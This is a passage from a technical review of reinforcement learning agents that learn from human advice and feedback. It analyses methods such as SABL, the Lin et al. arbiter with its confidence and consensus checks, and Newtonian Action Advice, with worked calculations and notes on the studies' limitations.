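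Advise has a single feedback likelihood L for correct and incorrect moves alike. Loftin and colleagues use two rates of silence: μ₊ for moves the teacher considers correct and μ₋ for moves the teacher considers incorrect. The teacher misjudges a move with probability ε, which corresponds to 1 − C in Advise. The probabilities of silence are then:

P(silence | correct move) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect move) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

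A reward-focused teacher with μ₊ at 0.1, μ₋ at 0.9 and ε at 0.05 stays silent after 14% of correct moves and 86% of incorrect ones. If the agent has four possible actions and no other information, one silence lowers the probability that its move was correct from 25% to about 5%. If the teacher mainly punishes, with μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, one silence raises that probability to about 67%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information, and the calculation reduces to the version of Advise with one best action per state.

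An algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) applies these formulas with rates that the experimenter sets in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers the rates. Once explicit labels have made the correct action clear in some states, the agent can check how often the teacher was silent after correct and incorrect moves there. It then picks the action with the highest value of

α × (number of "right" labels − number of "wrong" labels) + β × number of silences

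The first term is the net count D from Advise, weighted by α. The weight β is negative if the teacher seems to stay silent after mistakes and positive if they seem to stay silent after correct moves.

In the first study, SABL assumed a balanced teacher and so ignored silence. It learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as numerical reward. One of these counted silence as a reward of zero, so repeated silence cancelled earlier praise. In the second study, which had more experienced dog trainers, SABL succeeded in 23% of sessions and I-SABL in 50%. I-SABL had no clear advantage until the dog had learned three quarters of the task, presumably because it needed enough explicit labels to infer the teacher's habits.

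Loftin and colleagues also used simulated teachers on a 15-by-15 grid to measure how much misreading silence slows learning. The agent had to work out which of 192 possible policies the teacher wanted. The table gives the average number of steps it needed.

| Teacher | I-SABL | SABL, ignoring silence | SABL, silence as "wrong" | SABL, silence as "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
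| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

The margins of error are about 10 to 30 steps, so the small differences mean little. But ignoring silence more than doubled the training time with both unbalanced teachers, and interpreting it as the opposite of what the teacher meant usually prevented the agent from learning the task at all. The Pac-Man agent could recover from misleading labels because it also learned from the game's rewards, but the agent on the grid received no reward from its environment and so had no other evidence to correct the mistake.

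I-SABL assumes that a teacher's habits stay the same. This held in about 85% of sessions in the first study, but in 7% the person began by mainly rewarding and later punished mistakes as well. One participant deliberately tolerated early errors because the dog was new to the task. Such a teacher often stays silent after mistakes at first, but rarely does later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a general problem, since people's feedback depends on how the learner currently behaves as well as on the behaviour they want. The fixed videos in the Pac-Man experiment could not show this effect.

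### How often real teachers respond, tire and err

Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of the explicit labels in their two volunteer studies were wrong, and 3.4% in a study with paid workers. These rates correspond to C values of about 0.92 and 0.97, far above the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed. But the task was easy, since anyone could see where the rat was coming from. Some participants said they made mistakes because they pressed the wrong button or responded at the wrong moment.

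Errors also depend on the interface. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared the behaviour of simulated robots according to a given rule. They chose wrongly in 12.8% of cases when they saw two behaviours at a time, and in 10.8% when they used an interactive display of whole groups.

Teachers sometimes disagree because they use different standards, not because one of them has made an error. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it tried to pick three matching cards in the game Set. For the same failed attempt, some gave credit for each card that belonged to the solution, others for each matching rule the robot had satisfied, and most for both. A simple formula fitted each person's scores well, so people were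 fairly consistent by their own standards. Yet in simulations, models trained with some of these standards did significantly better than models trained with others. A single value of C cannot represent these different standards, because it counts a departure from one answer key as a mistake.

The amount of feedback varies even more between experiments. The Pac-Man volunteers labelled about 70% of moves, but they had nothing else to do and the game paused for them. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 48 people sorted crates beside a moving robot in a virtual workshop for up to 15 minutes. Four of them never gave any feedback. Of the rest, those who could comment whenever they liked did so about five times on average, while those prompted after every third crate answered about nine times.

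The prompts produced more feedback without measurably adding to people's mental workload, but the answers were less informative. They were 93% positive, compared with 78% for voluntary comments, and they matched less closely how safe people later said they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues note that the prompt appeared right after the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged a favourable answer. Even so, an agent that asks for a label at regular intervals may mostly collect routine approval and miss the moments when a person would have objected.

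People also put in less effort over time. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) followed people through five rounds in which they received positive feedback on their teaching. The share who increased their effort fell from 54% to 29% in one group and from 47% to 27% in the other. Tiredness is one possible reason, but Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people stop praising an agent once it seems to have learned the task. A teacher may therefore be silent because they are tired or because they are satisfied, and an agent that counts silence as approval will misread the tired teacher.

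## The arbiter: choosing between a random action, the network and the teacher

Advise needs a list of states and a probability for each action, but the agent in the Minecraft-like mazes has only images and Q-values. Lin and colleagues therefore dropped the idea of multiplying two policies. Instead, at each step, a component called the arbiter chooses whether the agent takes a random action, the network's action or the teacher's. It chooses by chance, with probabilities that depend on how long the agent has trained, how large the network's loss is, and how often the teacher has agreed with the network.

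The design resembles Knox and Stone's control sharing and has the same weakness, since the agent never weighs advice against its own estimates. But it avoids two problems of the earlier methods. It doesn't convert advice into points, so nobody has to decide how much advice is worth relative to the 100 points for the object. The agent also doesn't need to know the teacher's consistency C in advance.

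### The network and the action advisor

The network is the DQN of Mnih and colleagues, which has two layers of image filters, a layer of 256 units, and one output for each action. It passes the action with the highest Q-value to the arbiter. The agent trains on random samples of stored steps, so one good piece of advice can contribute to many updates. However, the agent does not record which actions came from the teacher.

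The arbiter receives advice through the action advisor, a second component that queries the teacher about each possible action in the current state. The teacher labels each action "good" or "bad", and the advisor picks one of the "good" actions at random. Lin and colleagues chose this format because several actions may be acceptable, and they note that the advisor could easily take graded preferences instead.

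The format changes what a given error rate means. Suppose only one of four actions is right, and the teacher judges each action separately with the same accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the advisor recommends the right action 77% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time, and the teacher approves of nothing about 7% of the time. At 80%, the advisor recommends the right action 59% of the time. At 50%, its advice is no better than a random pick and is right about one time in four. Lin and colleagues describe 50% accuracy as random feedback, which fits this reading.

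### Three checks and one decision

The exploration check comes first. If t is the number of the training episode, the probability of a random action is

p_explore = 1 before episode 600

p_explore = 0.01^((t − 600) / 1,400) from episode 600 to episode 2,000

p_explore = 0.01 afterwards

For the first 600 episodes, every action is random. The teacher therefore has no influence while the agent is still looking for its first reward, which is when even flawed advice could save the most time.

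The confidence check compares the network's current loss l with the highest loss so far, l_max. In a slightly tidier form than the original, the formula is

p_conf = 1 / (1 + ½ ln(l_max / l))

The name is confusing because an agent "passes" this check when it lacks confidence. When the loss is at its maximum, p_conf is 1 and the agent is ready to listen at every step. As the loss falls, p_conf falls too, and the agent relies more on its network.

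The consensus check uses a running score, p_cons, which rises when the teacher's action matches the network's and falls when it does not. Its purpose is to protect the agent from an unreliable teacher. Algorithm 1 in *Explore, Exploit or Listen* combines the three checks as follows:

1. With probability p_explore, take a random action.
2. Otherwise, make one random draw with probability p_conf and another with probability p_cons. If both succeed, ask the action advisor and take its action.
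3. If either draw fails, take the network's action.

The chances of the three outcomes are therefore

P(explore) = p_explore

P(listen) = (1 − p_explore) × p_conf × p_cons

P(exploit) = (1 − p_explore) × (1 − p_conf × p_cons)

The algorithm has no line for a step on which the teacher stays silent or approves of nothing, though Lin and colleagues write elsewhere that the arbiter takes the teacher's suggestion "if any". It also queries the teacher only in line 2 and the network only in line 3, so it never has both actions at the same step, and it needs both to update p_cons. A working program must query them more often than the algorithm indicates. If it queries the teacher at every step, the confidence check no longer saves the teacher any work.

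### A step at episode 1,300

Episode 1,300 is halfway between 600 and 2,000, so p_explore is 0.01^0.5, or 0.10. Suppose the loss is a quarter of its maximum and p_cons is 0.8. Half the natural logarithm of 4 is 0.69, so p_conf is 1 / 1.69, or 0.59. The agent explores with probability 0.10 and listens to the teacher with probability 0.9 × 0.59 × 0.8, or about 0.43. It follows the network with the remaining probability, 0.47.

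At this rate, an agent that takes 100 steps in an episode asks the teacher for advice about 43 times. The teacher judges four actions each time, so it gives about 170 answers per episode. If the arbiter needs the teacher's opinion at every step to update p_cons, the number is 400. No person took part in the experiments, so the results don't reflect this workload.

The chance of listening fades very slowly, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the loss:

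| Current loss as a share of its maximum | p_conf |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.59 |
| 1/10 | 0.46 |
| 1/100 | 0.30 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.18 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.13 |

Even after its loss has fallen a hundredfold, an agent with a trusted teacher still asks for advice on nearly a third of its steps. The loss would have to fall by a factor of about 66 million to bring p_conf down to 0.10. This only adds work if the teacher is good, but an agent with a bad teacher keeps taking bad advice long after it has learned to do better.

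The formula also depends on the highest loss so far, which a single step can set. When the network first trains on the step that picks up the object, it predicts a value near zero and the reward is 100, so the squared error is about 10,000. In a batch of 32 steps, the size Mnih and colleagues used, this raises the average loss to about 300. If the squared errors on other steps are around 1, the loss drops back to 1 on the next batch without such a step, and p_conf falls to 0.26. The agent would then rely mostly on a network that has trained on picking up the object only once. Mnih and colleagues prevented such jumps by setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. Lin and colleagues do not mention whether they did the same.

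### How the consensus score moves

The published rule for the consensus score is

p_cons ← max(1, p_cons) × 1.004 × d if the two actions match

p_cons ← p_cons × 0.998 × d if they differ

The factor d pulls the score towards 0.5. It is 1.001 when the score is below 0.5 and 0.999 when it is above. Lin and colleagues found the values 1.004 and 0.998 by experiment, and write that any pair with one value above 1 and the other below 1 should work.

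The "max" is probably a misprint for "min". As printed, any match raises the score to at least 1.003, and 1,000 matches in a row would raise it to about 20. A probability cannot exceed 1, and with a score of 20 the check would pass every time through nearly a thousand disagreements. With "min", the score can still reach 1.003 but no higher.

On that reading, the two factors combine into four possible changes:

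| Current score | Change after a match | Change after a mismatch | Share of matches that keeps the score steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | +0.3% | −0.3% | About 50% |
| Below 0.5 | +0.5% | −0.1% | About 17% |

The last column follows from the other two. Below 0.5, one match offsets five mismatches, so the score holds steady when one comparison in six is a match. Above 0.5, a match and a mismatch cancel almost exactly, so about half the comparisons must be matches to keep the score steady.

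The score climbs towards 1 if the teacher and the network agree on more than half of the steps, and falls towards 0 if they agree on fewer than a sixth. Between those rates it hovers around 0.5, because it rises when it is below 0.5 and falls when it is above. The score changes slowly, and needs about 230 steps to climb from 0.5 to 1 even if the two agree at every step.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (Frazier and Riedl, 2019), a later test without the consensus check, gave its agent four actions: walk forward, turn left, turn right and turn around. A teacher who named one of four actions at random would match the network's preferred action a quarter of the time. This is well above one in six, so the score would settle near 0.5, and the agent would follow the useless advice half as often as advice from a fully trusted teacher. With the numbers from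 episode 1,300, that is 27% of steps against 53%.

The outcome also depends on the number of actions, but the rule doesn't adjust for it. With eight actions, a random teacher would match the network one time in eight, and the score would fall towards 0, as it should. With only two, the teacher would match half the time, which is almost enough to count as trustworthy.

A perfect teacher scores little better at first. If the teacher is always right and each state has one best action, the teacher's advice matches the network's choice exactly when the network is right, so the score measures only the network's accuracy. It stays near 0.5 until the network picks the best action on more than half of the steps. This halves the teacher's influence while the network is making most of its mistakes. By the time the score approaches 1, the teacher usually recommends what the network would have done anyway.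 If the network starts with a strong habit, such as turning on the spot where the teacher keeps advising it to walk forward, the share of matches could fall below a sixth, and the agent would gradually stop listening even though the teacher is always right.

When a state has two good actions, the advisor picks one at random, so even a perfect network will match a perfect teacher only half the time. Counting any action that the teacher marked "good" as a match would solve this. The problem did not arise in the experiments because the simulated teacher had one best action for every position and direction.

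### Mazes, maps and learning curves

Lin and colleagues built their own copy of Minecraft in the Unity game engine. To save computing time, they stored several screenshots for each block and each of the four directions, and showed the agent one at random instead of rendering a new view. They used two maps, the harder of which had more and deeper dead ends and left the agent less room to correct a wrong turn. Pillars served as landmarks so that the corridors did not all look the same.

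The baseline was the same agent without the action advisor. After each training session, the agent did the task by itself, and the researchers recorded its reward. A teacher who was wrong half the time could therefore lower this reward only by harming the agent's training.

On the easy map, a perfect teacher made no difference, because the network soon found the best route alone. On the hard map, the agent with the arbiter reached the best policy sooner and much more reliably than the baseline. Its results also varied much less. Lin and colleagues plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles, which were very far apart for the baseline.

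The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of scores. Each point on the main curves is an average over 20 training sessions. The paper describes a session as ending when the agent finishes the task or runs out of time, so the 20 sessions might be 20 separately trained agents or 20 successive attempts by one agent. Successive attempts by one agent would be much weaker evidence that the method works reliably.

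The experiments also used only two maps, one easy and one hard, which is too few to support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that advice matters more as a map becomes more like a maze. Any other difference between the two maps could produce the same pattern. Frazier and Riedl, one of whom had worked on the 2017 experiments, later called these environments very simple and noted that the landmarks made them easier.

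Lin and colleagues switched off each check in turn to see what it contributed. With a perfect teacher, the confidence check alone worked best, and adding the consensus check made learning slightly slower. They attribute this to the consensus check being meant to steer the agent away from malicious advice. A more specific reason is that, in the score's arithmetic, the consensus check halves a perfect teacher's influence for as long as the network is wrong on most steps.

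They also plotted how often the agent asked for advice during a typical run on the hard map. Most requests came after the initial period of random exploration, and requests became rarer as the loss fell.

The experiments don't include any rival method for using feedback. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier methods relied on a finite list of states and could not run in a 3D world. Advise does need such a list, because it keeps a separate count for each state. But Knox and Stone's original version of control sharing used a learned model of the teacher's approval, and it worked in Mountain Car, where position and speed vary continuously. A version that used a neural network as the model would have been a natural comparison.

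### When half the teacher's judgements are wrong

Lin and colleagues then lowered the teacher's accuracy on the hard map in stages to 50%. At that level the agent did about as well as the baseline. They conclude that the technique is robust to errors and that the agent can benefit from any teacher that is more than 50% accurate. For comparison, they cite earlier work on human preferences that assumed people make errors 10% of the time.

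Following random advice is equivalent to exploring at random, which helps explain the result at 50%. At episode 1,300, with the loss at a quarter of its maximum and the consensus score at 0.5, the agent explores on 10% of its steps and follows random advice on another 27%. In effect, it takes a random action on 37% of its steps, compared with 50% for the baseline at the same point. It is not surprising that the two performed alike, since a Q-learning agent can learn from actions it would not have chosen and takes the final test without the teacher.

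This robustness may not extend to advice from people, whose mistakes are less random. Someone who repeats the same wrong advice at the same corner keeps sending the agent to the wrong place without making it explore anything new. Lin and colleagues, however, suspect that people would hinder the agent less than their simulated teacher, which occasionally gives absurd advice. Both could be true, because a person is less likely to make an absurd mistake but more likely to repeat a plausible one.

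The consensus check should have helped in this test, but it showed no clear benefit. With the check in place, the benefit of feedback seemed to disappear as accuracy fell, and Lin and colleagues write that how much it helps is "unclear". They point out that a few sessions in which the agent ran out of time can pull an average down sharply, so the curves may make the check look worse than it is. They are right about averages, but the check was meant to prevent such failures.

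The way the score moves may explain much of the result. Suppose that the teacher's judgements are 80% accurate. When the advisor offers an action, it is right about two times in three. If the network is right on half of the steps and the two make unrelated errors, their actions match on about 39% of steps. That keeps the score near 0.5, as with a random teacher, even though the advice would help such a network a great deal. The network has to be right on about 70% of steps before the score starts to climb.

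### The baseline's slower exploration

The baseline explored more than the agent with the arbiter. Both acted at random for the first 600 episodes. After that, the baseline's ε fell in a straight line to 0.0001 at episode 2,000, while the arbiter's p_explore fell along a curve that drops steeply at first. At episode 1,300, the baseline chose half of its actions at random, compared with 10% for the arbiter. The baseline did not reach 10% until about episode 1,860. Averaged over episodes 600 to 2,000, the rates were 50% for the baseline and 21% for the arbiter.

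An agent that acts at random half the time seldom completes a long route through a maze, so it has fewer successful attempts to learn from. Some of the arbiter's lead on the hard map might therefore come from its schedule. Lin and colleagues reply that they tuned the baseline's schedule to improve its performance. If they tried the arbiter's schedule and the baseline did worse with it, the difference in schedules helps the baseline, and the arbiter's faster learning comes from the teacher. This is plausible, since an agent without a teacher has to discover everything by chance and may need more exploration. But they do not list the schedules they tried. Running the baseline on the arbiter's schedule would have shown whether the schedule explains any of the lead.

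### A low loss and a bad policy

The confidence check relies on the idea that a network with a low loss chooses good actions. But the loss measures only how consistent the network's estimates are from one step to the next. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) investigated how far such estimates can be from the true values. They distinguish the Bellman error, which is the gap between an estimate and its target, from the value error, which is the gap between an estimate and the true value.

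The Bellman error and the value error can differ because errors in the network's estimates can cancel. If the network overestimates both the value of an action and the value of the best action in the next state by 10 points, then with γ at 0.99 the Bellman error is 10 − 9.9, or 0.1 points. Errors that vary at random from state to state do not cancel like this and produce a much larger Bellman error. Fujimoto and colleagues show that with γ at 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 point is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 points.

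Missing experience makes the problem worse. Their simplest example has two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The agent has seen the move from the first state to the second but has never acted in the second. The network can give the second state any value, and as long as the first state's value is consistent with it, the Bellman error on everything the agent has seen is zero. In a maze, the agent might know a corridor well but never have explored the room at the end. If the network gives the room a high value, it will give the corridor a high value too, and the agent will head for a room with no reward even though the loss is low.

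The same thing happens with ordinary algorithms on standard test tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues trained one set of networks to minimise the Bellman error directly, and another with targets from an older copy of the network, as in a DQN. On a million steps of experience gathered by the policy they were evaluating, the first set had lower Bellman errors but higher value errors. The mismatch was larger when the experience came from a different policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the conclusion that the Bellman error is a poor proxy for accuracy.

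These results only partly apply to the arbiter. Fujimoto and colleagues compared different methods of estimating the value of a fixed policy, whereas the arbiter compares one network's loss with the same network's earlier losses. The agent also doesn't need accurate values if it ranks the actions correctly. A network that overestimates every action by 10 points still plays perfectly, because the ranking is unchanged. The loss is a poor guide to whether errors are large enough to change the ranking. In the maze, ignoring the discount, a needless detour of two steps reduces the total reward by only 2 points. Errors of that size are small beside an early error of 100, but they can make the agent turn the wrong way.

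The loss can also rise while the agent is improving. *NormGym* (2026), a test of how well agents learn social norms, warns that this may happen simply because the scale of the Q-values is changing. An agent that has just discovered the object in the maze has larger values to estimate and may make larger errors. The arbiter would then make it listen to the teacher more often, although it knows more than before. A falling loss can mislead too. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) describes how training that reduces the error on stored steps can raise it on steps the network has not trained on, because each update also shifts the targets for other steps. The effect is worst in small networks trained on large batches.

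The most direct way to find out whether a policy is good is to run it, as *NormGym* recommends. Lin and colleagues already did this when they tested the agent without help after every session, so they could have based the confidence check on those rewards. However, rewards are noisy. When Mnih and colleagues tracked average reward during training, it fluctuated so much that learning seemed to make no steady progress, because a small change in the network can lead the agent into quite different states. They found that the average of the highest predicted Q-values on a fixed set of states rose much more smoothly, but this measures predicted rewards rather than the rewards the agent actually gets.

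The confidence check, which uses the loss, was the most useful part of the arbiter in the experiments, but this does not show that the loss itself was informative. The loss tends to fall as training goes on, so the check makes the agent listen often at first and less often later. A fixed schedule would do the same. Lin and colleagues did not compare the two, so their results do not show whether using the loss is better.

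The agent also can't use a single loss for the whole network to identify where it needs help. An agent that has mastered the first half of a maze and never reached the second is equally likely to ask for advice in both. It wastes requests on corridors it knows, and at an unfamiliar junction it may rely on the network, which hasn't been trained on that part of the maze. Later methods estimate the agent's uncertainty separately in each state.

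### Silence treated as wrong advice

Lin and colleagues state that their technique also works when the teacher gives no feedback. Their simulated teacher had a setting for how often it answered, but the published results vary only its accuracy. The claim is an inference from the test with wrong answers, which gives some indication of how the agent would cope without feedback because a missing answer can be interpreted as a wrong one.

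However, wrong advice and silence affect the agent differently. Wrong advice adds exploration because it makes the agent take an action that the network would not have chosen. If the agent is stuck moving back and forth between two squares, a wrong suggestion may free it. If the teacher is silent and the network acts instead, the agent stays stuck. An agent whose teacher is always silent is therefore the baseline with the arbiter's faster exploration schedule. If the slower schedule made the baseline stronger, as Lin and colleagues report, this agent would probably do worse.

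When a teacher answers only some of the time, the effect on the agent depends on how the consensus score treats silent steps. If a silent step leaves the score unchanged, the agent only misses the advice. If silence is interpreted as a wrong answer and counts as a mismatch, the share of matches can never exceed the share of steps on which the teacher answers. A perfect teacher who answers one time in ten would then fall below the threshold of one in six, so the score would sink towards 0 and the agent would learn to ignore the teacher. At one answer in three, the score could not stay above about 0.5 for long. Real teachers can easily be this quiet. The people who commented on a robot did so about five times in up to 15 minutes.

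### Corrections count as errors

The consensus check has a more basic problem than its constants, which is that it penalises corrections and mistakes alike. Advice changes what the agent does only when it differs from the network's choice, and each such difference lowers the teacher's score. The check can work late in training, when the network is usually right and a teacher who often disagrees is probably wrong, but by then the agent has little need for a teacher. Lin and colleagues do not discuss this objection. The pull towards 0.5 softens it, since an agent that disagrees with its teacher on three steps out of four will still listen some of the time.

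A better test would compare the advice with something other than the action the agent currently prefers, such as the teacher's earlier advice and the rewards that followed it. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) does this as part of a method that gives advice three scores. For each state, the algorithm keeps the last ten pieces of advice. An action gets a consistency score of 1 if all ten recommend it and 0 if half or fewer do. The second score depends on the highest total reward the agent has earned in any episode in which the teacher gave that advice in that state. The third depends on signs that the teacher is uncertain, such as a slow response or facial movements. The agent's trust in the advice is the lowest of the three scores. Correcting the agent therefore doesn't reduce its trust in the teacher's advice,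 provided that the corrections are consistent and lead to good results.

Keeping a separate score for each state also allows for a teacher who is reliable in some places and not in others. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz pointed out in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020) that feedback quality can depend on the state and the action, for instance when a vision system loses sight of objects beyond a certain range. The arbiter has one consensus score for the whole maze, so bad advice at one confusing corner makes the agent less likely to listen to the teacher in every state.

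Scherf and colleagues tested the idea with 28 people who advised a robot on sorting objects into boxes. The correct box depended on an object's weight, which only the robot could sense, but the objects and boxes had matching colours. People tended to recommend the wrong box but give good advice about the other steps, such as going to the object and grasping it. The researchers then trained agents on the recorded advice. Those that used the first two scores learned faster than both agents with no advice and agents whose confidence in their own policy simply rose with time.

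The colours did not correspond to the weights, so a person who sorted by colour would send some heavy objects to one box and some to the other. This advice probably looked inconsistent to the robot, which received only the weight. In a separate test on a small grid, a simulated teacher gave the same wrong advice every time in one state. The first two scores gave no advantage over the timer, and agents using either the scores or the timer learned more slowly than agents with no teacher. Adding a simulated version of the third score, in which the teacher usually showed uncertainty when wrong, made agents learn faster than those with no teacher, although a person who is confidently and consistently wrong would not show that uncertainty.

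## Advice that stays in force: a second Minecraft test

Lin and colleagues used mazes with pillars as landmarks, and the arbiter could ask the teacher for advice at any step. Frazier and Riedl tested the arbiter again in 2019 under harder conditions. Many places on their Minecraft map looked the same, and the simulated teacher gave advice on at most 5% of steps. They compared the arbiter with Newtonian Action Advice, a method in which the agent keeps following an instruction for several steps.

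### Places that look alike

Perceptual aliasing occurs when different places produce nearly identical images. In Minecraft it is worst directly in front of a wall, because the block textures repeat and the wall hides distant landmarks. A corridor between two hedges also looks much the same from every point along it.

A DQN has to give identical images the same Q-values. Suppose two junctions look the same, but turning left is worth 100 at the first and 0 at the second, and the values for turning right are reversed. If the agent visits both equally often, the network's estimates settle near 50 for both actions, however long it trains on those images, and the agent has no basis for choosing at either junction.

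Advice for a single step helps little. After that step the agent faces another stretch of hedge, and it may turn round again because of the same poor estimates. With an instruction that lasts several steps, the agent gets further without relying on the image. Frazier and Riedl describe the teacher as a memory aid, because the agent has to learn that the view may hardly change for a while even when it is going the right way.

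### A fixed cut-off for confidence

Frazier and Riedl kept the arbiter's confidence formula but changed how the agent uses it. In the original, the score is the probability of passing the check that leads to the teacher. In the new version, the agent uses its own network only when the score is at most 0.25, and otherwise looks for advice. The cut-off translates into a loss as follows:

1 / (1 + ½ ln(l_max / l)) ≤ 0.25

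1 + ½ ln(l_max / l) ≥ 4

ln(l_max / l) ≥ 6

l ≤ e^(−6) × l_max ≈ 0.0025 × l_max

The loss must therefore fall to about 0.25% of its highest value before the agent relies on its network. When the loss is at 1% of its maximum, the original arbiter would pass the confidence check 30% of the time, whereas the new agent follows any advice it has. Once the loss is below the cut-off, the new agent ignores all advice, so a bad teacher eventually loses all influence.

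The new formula also uses a loss specific to the current state, the smallest of the losses for the four actions there. The agent could use this to identify where it needs help. But calculating a loss requires a target, which the agent has only for an action it has carried out. Frazier and Riedl do not explain how they obtained the other losses. Because the formula uses the smallest loss, one well-predicted action, such as turning on the spot, is also enough to make the agent confident.

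They left out the consensus check to focus on aliasing, so the agent had no measure of the teacher's reliability. Advice waited in a queue and expired after a while, so the agent could carry it out a few steps late.

### The map and the results

The map measured 20 by 20 blocks, with high walls around the edge and a hedge corridor in the middle. The agent had to reach a character on the far side. It lost 0.5 points per action and earned 1,500 for reaching the corridor's entrance, another 1,500 for reaching its exit, and 15,000 for reaching the character.

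Newtonian Action Advice treats an instruction like a push, and "friction" determines how soon the agent stops following it. Frazier and Riedl chose a cautious setting of two steps. Because it rarely makes sense to keep turning, the teacher named a compass direction instead of an action. An agent that faces east and receives "north" turns left and then walks forward twice. One instruction can thus produce three useful actions, while the arbiter's agent may get only a turn. This richer instruction, rather than persistence itself, may explain some of the difference between the two methods.

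The teacher gave advice on 5% or 1% of steps, with an accuracy of 100% or 50%. At 50% accuracy, it gave random advice half the time. If it picked that advice from all four actions, it was still right about 62% of the time overall. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a teacher with 50% accuracy was right only about 25% of the time, so the two tests are not comparable at that setting.

Each agent trained for at least 250 episodes in each of the four conditions, and the experimenters repeated this for at least five sessions per method. An episode ended at the goal or after 1,000 actions. The baseline without a teacher struggled to learn within this limit, so the experimenters allowed it 1,500. Both advised agents still learned much faster. Newtonian Action Advice learned faster than the arbiter and did clearly better when advice was frequent and accurate. Agents did better with accurate advice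 and with frequent advice.

Maps of where the agents spent their time support the aliasing explanation. The baseline lingered near the start and in the first half of the corridor, often following the hedge. The arbiter's agent behaved similarly, although it did learn the task. The Newtonian agent moved through the corridor more evenly and spent more time near the goal.

With advice on 5% of steps, the two agents used advice about equally often, averaging 73 times per episode for the Newtonian agent and 76 for the arbiter's agent. The teacher could give only about 50 pieces of advice in 1,000 steps, so these figures presumably include repeated use of the same piece. Over all conditions, the averages were 57 and 42. If each condition counts equally in these averages, the Newtonian agent used advice about 41 times per episode when the teacher gave advice on 1% of steps, and the arbiter's agent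 only about 8 times. Frazier and Riedl suspect that the arbiter's agent became confident while following the edge of the maze and then ignored advice to move away from it. If so, the agent had a low loss despite a bad policy.

Five sessions per method are enough to support a large difference, such as the one between the advised agents and the baseline, but not a small one. A standard significance test on two groups of five would reliably detect only a gap about twice as large as the typical spread between sessions of the same method. It is therefore less certain that Newtonian Action Advice outperforms the arbiter, or which method copes better with a particular mixture of rare and wrong advice.

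Frazier and Riedl also rotated the map by 90 degrees after training and let the Newtonian agent continue learning. It relearned the task in fewer than 40 episodes, which they take as evidence that its network had learned something general. But an agent with a first-person view sees the same walls and corridors on a rotated map, so a new layout would have been a much harder test.

### How people experience an obedient agent

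Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh designed the original method, described in *Newtonian Action Advice*, for people who find it tiring to repeat themselves. In their test game, the agent had to find an injured person on a small grid and reach the exit while avoiding radiation. Each instruction lasted five steps, so a simulated teacher needed only "down" and "right" for the agent to finish in 10 steps from the first episode onwards. With four instructions, the agent took a 12-step route that kept away from the radiation. This route earned 100 points instead of 102, but the agent kept to it because it always put the person's instructions first.

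Krening and Feigh then asked 24 people without machine learning expertise to train two agents by voice. One took directions, and the other learned from praise and criticism through policy shaping, the method behind Advise. People found the agent that took directions less frustrating, easier to understand, quicker to respond and more intelligent. They gave the two agents statistically equal amounts of input. *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) quotes one participant who felt "powerless to direct future actions" when limited to criticism, especially when the agent was about to jump into the radiation.

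This comparison does not separate the form of the feedback from obedience, because the agent that took directions always did what it was told. Later experiments varied obedience directly. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, asked 24 people to guide agents through a Minecraft maze that they could see only in part, and another 30 to do so with water hazards added. The participants compared four agents:

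- one followed each instruction for one step
- one followed it for five steps
- one followed it with a probability of 60%
- one waited two seconds before following it

People rated the unreliable agent worst. When explaining what had frustrated them, 67% of people in the first study and 50% in the second mentioned whether the agent complied. The original arbiter decides by chance whether to listen, so a person would see the agent ignore good advice for no apparent reason, and might give up before it had learned the task.

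The agent that followed instructions for five steps was the easiest to understand, but the one-step agent earned the most reward. That seems to contradict the simulated test, in which persistence improved performance. One explanation is that these teachers could press a key at any time, so they had less need for instructions to last. Five steps can also take an agent past a turn. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people sometimes gave extra advice to change the agent's direction midway.

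### Remembering advice between visits

The original method has a second kind of persistence. The agent stores each instruction with its current state and obeys it again whenever it returns to that state. If following an instruction takes the agent to a state with no stored advice, the agent stores the instruction there too. The teacher can correct a mistake by giving a new instruction, which replaces the old one, but the agent cannot correct it by learning from rewards.

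Krening and Feigh found this danger in a simulation where the agent checked for advice on 20% of steps. Agents that followed each instruction for five steps did better at first than agents that followed it for one, but later did worse. An agent told to go right could reach a wall while still following the instruction, store "right" as the advice for that square, and then walk into the wall repeatedly. Krening and Feigh blame the simulated teacher because a person would quickly correct this mistake, which is a reasonable explanation as long as the person is still watching.

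*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) instead phases out stored advice using probabilistic policy reuse, another way of choosing between exploring, exploiting and listening. The agent always follows new advice. Where it has only stored advice, it follows that advice 80% of the time in the first episode and otherwise uses epsilon-greedy. With ε at 0.1, it therefore takes its own best action on about 18% of these visits and a random action on about 2%. The chance of reusing advice falls by 5% per episode. If this means five percentage points, it reaches zero after 16 episodes.

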